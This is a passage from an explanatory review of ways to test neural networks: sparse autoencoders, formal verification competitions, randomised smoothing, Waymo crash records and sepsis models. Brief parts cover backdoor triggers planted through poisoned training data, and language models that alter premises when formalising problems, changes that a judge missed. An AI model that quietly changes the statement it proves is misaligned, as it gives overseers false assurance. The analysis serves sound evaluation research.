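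Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers, adding a narrow layer just before the output. For classes other than the true and target ones, they compared each attack's effect on the scores with the effect they expected from interference. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Interference in this layer explains the pattern of attacks well when the layer is very narrow, but the networks did not become robust when it was wider. Shi and colleagues report that the networks' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat across the different widths. Interference in earlier layers, or something else, may account for some of the remaining vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

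### Fragile patterns or crowded storage?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data. They argue that some patterns that predict the label are easy to reverse with a small change, and that any network that relies on them will be vulnerable. On the superposition account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the ones that decide the answer. Giving a network more room to represent features should therefore make it more robust if the superposition account is right, but not necessarily if Ilyas and colleagues are right.

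Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack works by faintly activating many useful features at once. A network trained on attacked images could then still learn something useful from them, so the mislabelling experiment does not decide between the two accounts. Both can also explain why attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues treat them as complementary, and Nakkiran's black and white images show that overfitting is another cause.

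The two accounts have different consequences for testing. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a list of features will include some that no person would think to test. If interference is the main cause, each feature might be fully interpretable, but a tester who checked them one or a few at a time would miss the failure. In the example with 1,000 features, each is so faint that a tester would record it as absent.

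### Splitting activity into readable features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activity they share. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction, and each z is the strength of the corresponding feature. On any one input, most z values are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the z values, which keeps the number of active features small. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, the autoencoder turns 2,304 numbers into 73,728 candidate features. Researchers then name each feature by reading the inputs that activate it most.

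These names can mislead. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that activated a direction most strongly. They found one in 80% of cases for the network's own units, 82% for random directions, and 14% for random sets of sentences.

The penalty can also keep a feature that seems clear from activating on some inputs that fit its description. Shi and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" also carries the information about its first letter, so using that feature alone lowers the penalty and gives an equally good reconstruction. A tester who relied on the S feature's label would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the S in "short".

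Autoencoders also leave some of the activity unexplained. Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variation in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, but that percentage does not measure how much of the model's behaviour they explained. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, who divided a language model's internal representation of a concept into a small part, with 6% to 7% of the variation, and a large remainder. Replacing the small part with that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. The activity that an autoencoder leaves unexplained could therefore have a large effect on the model's behaviour even if it is a small part of the total.

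### Rare features and random baselines

To test whether autoencoders recover the right features, researchers need data whose features they already know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and many were rare, as in real networks. All four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

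The recovered features were almost all common. This is a problem for testers, because a fault that random testing misses may well depend on a feature that is rarely active. The autoencoder has few examples of such a feature to learn from, and leaving the feature out barely affects the reconstruction.

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, on how well descriptions of their features predicted when the features were active. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding named concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing specific facts. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Some other tests do distinguish the two kinds. On one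 that Shi and colleagues mention, based on precise edits to how a model handles a grammar task, autoencoders with random directions did much worse than ordinary ones.

### Stability across training runs

If an autoencoder recovers a model's real features, a second one trained with a different random seed should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

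The share of features that reappear across training runs depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time, about 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. Measurements from a single run predicted fairly well which features would reappear, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. A tester may therefore not need to train many autoencoders to know which features to distrust.

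The instability may also be less serious than it sounds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the model's output. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to superficial properties of rare text. Together they often described the same small region of the space using different axes, so a tester could rely on the region but not on the name of any one feature in it.

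### Comparison with simpler probes

Testers who already know which property they are looking for can use a method that takes less work. They can collect examples with and without the property, record the network's activity on each, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from that activity.

Shi and colleagues review several comparisons of probes with sparse autoencoders, and the probes usually perform better. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma models, and methods that learned from labelled examples outperformed sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as scarce data, wrong labels or a distribution shift. Autoencoders did better on some data sets but worse on average under every condition.

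A probe can find only a property that someone has already named, while an autoencoder produces candidate features that nobody has to specify in advance. Testers who worry about unknown faults have more need of unspecified features, but these comparisons do not measure how well an autoencoder finds them. An autoencoder that is mediocre at detecting known concepts could still be worth using if it occasionally found an important unknown one.

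### A failure that the features revealed

The best case for this use of features comes from SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues published in 2025 and Shi and colleagues review in detail. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to infer people's professions from the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, as if every nurse were a woman and every professor a man. A test set with the same pattern could not have shown whether the classifier was using profession or gender.

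The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify 67 features that influenced the classifier's answer. A person read the inputs that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. These judgments were enough to predict that the classifier would fail on people whose gender did not match the pattern, without any examples of such people. On a balanced test set, its accuracy was only 24.4% for the group on which it did worst.

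Switching off the 55 features raised this figure to 76.0%, while switching off 55 randomly chosen features left it at 24.4%. Retraining the classifier without the irrelevant features brought the figure to 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data. With the larger Gemma-2-2B, switching off features raised the figure only from 18.2% to 50.0%, but retraining brought it to 92.9%.

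This is good evidence that reading features can expose a shortcut that an ordinary test set hides. But the researchers planted the shortcut themselves and made it as strong as possible, and the person reading the features knew the task and which kind of cue was misleading. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody compared the method with a simple probe for gender, which might have found the problem with less work. The evidence would be more convincing if people found an unknown fault in a working model by reading its features, and tests then confirmed it.

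### Features that nobody has found

Even such a case would not rule out other faults in a model. If a person reads every feature on the list and finds nothing suspicious, the model may still rely on a feature that is not on the list.

It's hard to estimate how many features an autoencoder misses. If two autoencoders each found 131,000 of a model's features at random, and 30% of those in one also appeared in the other, the model would have about 437,000 features. But the true number could be far higher, because both autoencoders tend to find the same common features and miss the same rare ones. It could also be lower, because two features that look different may describe the same region of activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses. Templeton and colleagues expected that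 even their largest autoencoder, with about 34 million features, fell short of a full list by orders of magnitude.

Testers can measure an autoencoder's reconstruction error on every input, so they can see where it does badly. Shi and colleagues report that larger autoencoders tend to have high error on the same inputs as smaller ones, so the errors are not just due to chance. Testers could concentrate ordinary tests on those inputs, where the list of features is least complete. They would need a separate experiment to find out whether models also fail more often on them.

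## Mathematical proofs about a whole region of inputs

Verification is a mathematical proof that a model meets a specification on every input in a defined region. For a digit classifier, the region might be every image that differs from a particular image of a 4 by at most 0.01 in each pixel, and the specification might be that the model labels every one of them "4". The proof does not require a complete list of the network's features. The weights determine every output, so a program can calculate from them which outputs are possible across the region.

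### Bounds and cases in a small network

Many networks use a formula called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose a developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest kind of proof bounds each step separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. The second unit does too, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. It allows for both units reaching 1 together, which cannot happen because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are never both positive.

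Splitting the region into cases removes the impossible combination. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit gives 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit gives 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

Verifiers, the programs that carry out such proofs, can often avoid splitting by using straight lines as bounds. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

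y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no cases. In larger networks, the lines usually leave some slack, which can build up from layer to layer until the verifier has to split the proof into cases.

Each split treats one unit as either active, passing its input through, or inactive, outputting zero. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could require 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

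In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that a verifier can often avoid most of these cases. They studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 in a single layer. Their algorithm lets some units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and only occasionally splits a unit into cases. The team used it to prove, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

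### What worst-case hardness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a failing input quickly confirms the failure, but no known method can quickly find such an input in every case where one exists.

No known verifier is fast on every network, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes a small ReLU network with one input for each variable. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses, and inputs in between never give a higher output than the best choice of 0s and 1s. Proving that the output cannot reach the total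 number of clauses is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

Some security properties are even harder to verify, such as whether a network contains a trigger. A trigger is a small patch that makes the network give a chosen answer whatever the rest of the image shows, and an attacker may plant one by tampering with the training data. Checking robustness means determining whether any permitted change fools the network, whereas checking for a trigger means determining whether some patch produces the chosen label on every image that carries it, so each candidate patch needs its own proof. A patch of 3 by 3 grey pixels has 256^9 possible versions, about 5 × 10^21.

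Complexity theorists sort such questions into levels by how often they switch between "is there" and "for every". Robustness checking is on the first level. Wurm proved that trigger detection for ReLU networks is as hard as anything on the second level if the patch's pixel values come from a fixed list. Most theorists believe the levels differ. If they do, no method can answer every trigger question with a number of robustness checks that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

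Many existing detectors simplify the search by letting pixels take values that no real trigger could have. In one of Wurm's examples, this makes a clean network appear to have a trigger. The formal definition is also stricter than real attacks require, since it excludes a patch that works on 99% of images.

If the usual assumptions in complexity theory are right, these results rule out a verifier that is complete and fast on every network. They concern the hardest networks of each size, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Wurm notes that even a second-level problem may have easy instances. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify.

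How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights express its function. The program ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. It rewrites the network so that verifiers can no longer determine in advance whether certain units are active.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year on shared questions, each pairing a network with a region and a property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 24 main sets of questions, up from 16 in 2025. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

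| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for all points in a box around a sentence's variants | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifier | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label under a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
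| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label under small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label under changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original proof attempts on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those questions allowed only one pixel to change. It left more than a third of the questions about tiny transformers open.

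The overall success rate of 94% covers questions that the organisers and entrants chose, often leaving out easy ones, so it is not an estimate for questions in general. While preparing for the competition, one group ran α,β-CROWN on a less selective set of questions, using 10,000 test images for each of six networks that the group had trained to be verifiable. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 5% of the 60,000 questions unsettled, and 14% of those for the worst network.

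Training for verifiability also lowered accuracy. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, the network that did best could be proven correct on only 35% of CIFAR-10 images, and it classified just 57% of unaltered images correctly. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues described classified about 74% correctly under attacks of the same size and 94% without them. The two networks are different, but the comparison suggests that networks can be proven correct on far fewer images than they classify correctly under the best attacks.

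A faulty verifier can also report a proof that is wrong. Nobody knows most of the right answers in advance, so the organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. To catch faulty verifiers, one set of questions includes planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. On that set, the organisers penalised the winner once and the fourth-placed tool eight times.

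Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. It received ten penalties on other sets. The designers of the transformer questions removed most images with known adversarial examples, and warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's 200 proofs may all be correct, but the competition provides no way to tell. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that others can check.

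Many verifiers also treat a model's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels may count as a failure on one machine and not on another.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for large networks without analysing their weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. To label an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each number in the image. If f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the next most common with probability p_B, then g gives the same label to every image within a distance of

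R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. For example, if σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The guarantee works because moving the image slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Suppose there are two classes, and f gives the top label to a share p_A of the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier for which this share would fall most after the move. Its boundary is straight and perpendicular to the direction of the move. After a move of length r, even this classifier gives the top label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) of the new cloud. That share stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for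 R with p_B = 1 − p_A.

More noise allows proofs to cover larger distances but also hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each distance.

| Guaranteed distance | Images correct with a guarantee | Unaltered images correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The underlying network was a ResNet-50, which is about 76% accurate when trained and used in the ordinary way. A distance of 1 allows 1,000 pixels to change by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers by 0.0078, the limit in the example of the sloth and the race car, amounts to a distance of about 3, and only 12% of images had a guarantee at that distance.

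Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image. Each guarantee had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. As with the rule of three, a perfect record in a finite sample supports only a limited guarantee, so even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the guaranteed distance is at most about 4σ. Labelling an image without a guarantee took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but g then gave no label for 12% of images.

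The guarantee applies to g, so developers who deploy f alone do not get it. It also means only that the label will stay the same, so it can hold even when the label is wrong.

Later methods remove the noise before classification, so developers can use an existing classifier without retraining it. The experiments in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) began with a network that classified 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. However, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that the cleaned images can differ noticeably from the originals, which creates a distribution shift of its own. They improved the guarantees by training the classifier on the noise that most disrupted its classifications.

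### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied very small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every input would give its exact accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes about 17 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. But if the model works by picking out the largest number and then copying it, a program can check those two steps separately instead of trying every combination.

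*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which researchers turn their explanation of how a model works into a program that reads the model's weights and calculates a worst-case bound on its accuracy. If the explanation is mistaken, the bound will be weaker or the proof longer, but the bound will still be true. The strength of the bound therefore also tests the explanation, and does so more strictly than asking whether a feature's name seems to fit.

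Gross and colleagues found that greater understanding gave shorter proofs. The main obstacle was the accumulation of small, apparently unstructured errors that the explanation did not cover. A worst-case proof has to assume that these errors all add up in the harmful direction. Superposition may make this problem worse in larger networks, since it causes many features to interfere slightly with each other. The models had only one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model, so the experiment shows that the idea can work but not that it will scale. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst possible ones.

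### Which requirements can become regions?

A proof about small pixel changes is no evidence about snow, a new camera or a harmful sentence. Proving something about those requires writing them as mathematical regions, which is easiest when the inputs are a few physical quantities. The ACAS Xu inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so "far enough away" can be written directly as a range of numbers.

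The competition also includes attempts at less convenient requirements, such as those involving camera movement. These questions allow shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Their designers calculated the range of values each pixel takes during the movement and asked for a proof over all combinations of those values, including many that no camera position would produce. The winner settled 99 of 100 such questions, but a camera on a moving robot travels much further between pictures than the questions allow.

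Another set of 72 questions covers handwritten digits that slant to one side. Its designers trained a second network to draw the slanted digits and attached it to the classifier, so a range of the second network's settings represents a range of slants. Several tools settled all the questions. A similar method might work for snowy roads, but the proof would cover only those that the second network can draw.

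For text, the designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all these lists. The winner settled all 1,080 questions, finding counterexamples in 662 of them. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proofs also cover only a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers.

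Some requirements are easy to state exactly. A lender may want a risk score never to fall when a risk factor rises, and Wurm shows that checking this is about as hard as checking robustness. A developer may want a model's output not to depend appreciably on a private part of its input. Requiring no dependence at all is easier to state, but almost any trained network would fail that test by a trivial amount. Wurm places the problem of checking for appreciable dependence a level higher in computational complexity.

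Even with a suitable region, most proofs about images cover only the inputs around particular test images. If a developer proves that a model is robust around 35% of those test images, they still have only a statistical estimate of the share for new images.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees to cover an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide the evidence themselves, as builders of other safety-critical systems do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this approach is plausibly feasible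 and that the resulting systems could remain competitive.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several ways to pursue this goal, including extracting an algorithm that a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove correct. It compares this to a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. The approach is therefore least promising for tasks such as recognising a cat.

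The main objection is that a formal proof covers every case within a model of the world but is only as good as that model, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out. If the model leaves out black ice, a car may still crash despite a valid proof that it always stops in time. Supporters can reply that a written world model at least exposes its assumptions to criticism, while a test set leaves most of them unstated. But the Singapore document acknowledges that suitable world models are still hard to build.

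*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises the more abstract objection that any fixed, sound proof system has limits on instances that contain more information than the system can describe, regardless of computing power. This matters less for the questions in the competition. If a network uses only ReLU units and linear inequalities define the region and the property, splitting into cases will eventually settle the question, though it may take too long to be useful.

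### AI-written proofs

AI systems can now write long proofs that a program checks line by line. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that formal verification used to take a great deal of labour and that few engineers could use the tools. It predicts that coding agents will make verification cheaper and more widely practical. The 2026 competition supports this prediction. Two developers built its second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties.

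These advances make it much easier to find proofs, but a proof of the wrong statement is of little use. A developer who wants a chatbot never to help with a crime has no exact statement of that goal to start from, unlike a mathematician working on a famous conjecture, and a language model asked to write one may get it wrong. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on translating 303 logic problems into formal statements and then proving them. Some translations changed a premise or replaced one concept with another, and an automatic judge missed some of these changes. A proof checker would still accept a valid proof of the altered statement. The sample was too small to show how common this is.

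*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, also found that when requirements for AI agents are automatically translated into a formal language, the results usually follow its grammar but often fail to capture the intended meaning, so a proof based on them may give false assurance. The only approach the survey found in real products was checking an agent's actions as it works, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agent completing its task safely.

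AI-written proofs are likely to help most with the ordinary software around a model. For example, a rule that an agent cannot change certain files can be stated exactly, and a proof that the operating system enforces it would hold whatever the network does. The proof would not cover harm the agent could do with the files it can still change.

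## Records of systems in use

A proof of robustness covers only a set of inputs that someone has described in advance, but a system in use also receives others, such as sensor data from a flooded road or messages from a user who wants agreement with a false belief. Records of use therefore sample the distribution that matters most, and they can contain far more inputs than any test set.

Records of systems in use are less informative than an experiment that runs two fixed models on the same inputs and checks every answer. The records don't show how another system would have handled the same input, many failures go unnoticed, and the developer may replace the model every few weeks. These gaps are smaller for driverless cars than for most systems, because crashes leave visible damage and US regulators require companies to report them.

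### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, publishes a detailed crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles in five cities without a human driver, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). They had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than Waymo estimates for average human drivers over the same distance, and 82% fewer involving any injury.

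These percentages depend on the estimate for human drivers. Waymo bases this estimate on police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary greatly from place to place. The estimate is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix.

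Waymo also raises the figure for human drivers' injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be roughly 73%. Waymo does not correct the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The table shows some of Waymo's results for the 220.6 million miles to March 2026. The first three rows are calculated from its published rates, and the others are its own counts.

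| Type of crash | Human baseline | Waymo | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 50 | 3 | Yes |
| Any injury | About 863 | About 156 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 371 | About 66 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 206 | 11 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed, one vehicle running into the back of another | 48 | 28 | Yes |
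| Airbag deployed, head-on collision | 11 | 8 | No |
| Airbag deployed, collision following an earlier one | 25 | 17 | No |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the difference from the 50 expected from the baseline is too large to be due to chance. If the baseline is right, the true reduction is between about 83% and 99%, at 95% confidence.

Deaths are still too rare to judge separately, and Waymo doesn't report them as a separate category. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would barely be enough to show an improvement.

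For *Rise of the machines* (2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of each reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. By this standard, Waymo's driverless taxis crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

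ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own comparison shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies counted different kinds of crash over different periods, so both San Francisco figures may be right, but the size of the reported benefit depends on these choices. Teoh and colleagues also warn that people will not be able to keep reading every report by hand as fleets grow.

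Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its taxis had 90% lower injury claims than recent car models. This is a stricter comparison than one with average human drivers, who include people driving old cars as well as people who are drunk. Empty cars could explain some of the drop in injuries, since Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in California data that nearly half of the taxis' miles carry no passenger. But Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The evidence is strong that these taxis crash less than human drivers on the streets where they have mostly been driving.

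### Floods and closed freeways

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, an empty Waymo taxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because, by NHTSA's description, the software might slow the car and then drive it into standing water. Waymo had not corrected this fault before the taxi reached the flood, despite more than 220 million driverless miles and whatever tests the company had run.

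The gap is larger for freeways, which Waymo left out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles on them. The crash figures therefore cannot show how safe its taxis are there. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep going. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred the taxis from its freeways starting 11 November, after three of them entered an active closure on Highway 101. The state's regulator cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

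Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and temporarily restricted freeway driving elsewhere while it reviewed its performance. Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of problems with closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A crash rate barely reflects faults like these until somebody is hurt, so regulators also need reports of dangerous behaviour that causes no damage.

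### When the software changes

An update can also add a fault to a system with a good record. Waymo's taxis sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests that the August update introduced the fault. Waymo said it had finished installing the correction by 17 November.

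A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. As with the Go programs, fixing the known examples may not fix the general problem.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison. Human drivers would have about three crashes with serious injuries in 13 million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would need to drive more than that distance without any such crash to show, from its own record, that it was safer than people in this respect. Waymo's taxis covered about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or 3.9 million a week, so this would take the whole fleet more than three weeks.

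For deaths, the same calculation gives about 16 months, but the August and November releases were only 11 weeks apart. Miles driven on earlier versions still provide some evidence about later ones, to the extent that the versions are alike.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage a patient's organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical record software, made a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was simpler than a deep network, but as with deep networks, it was unclear whether the developer's test results would hold for patients at other hospitals.

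Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

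At the alarm setting tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those in which the patient developed sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so a doctor would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. But moving the alarm threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms. It doesn't change the AUC, so it could not have closed the gap in AUC. Some of that gap may come from how the two groups defined sepsis.

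*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found a further problem in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun testing or treating the patient for sepsis. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that a doctor was already worried, as the skin cancer network did on surgical ink. A model that does this can look accurate in old records without helping anyone.

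Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied a neural network used in two emergency departments in San Diego. The network can withhold a score when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, the in-hospital death rate after the network was introduced was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, a relative fall of 17%.

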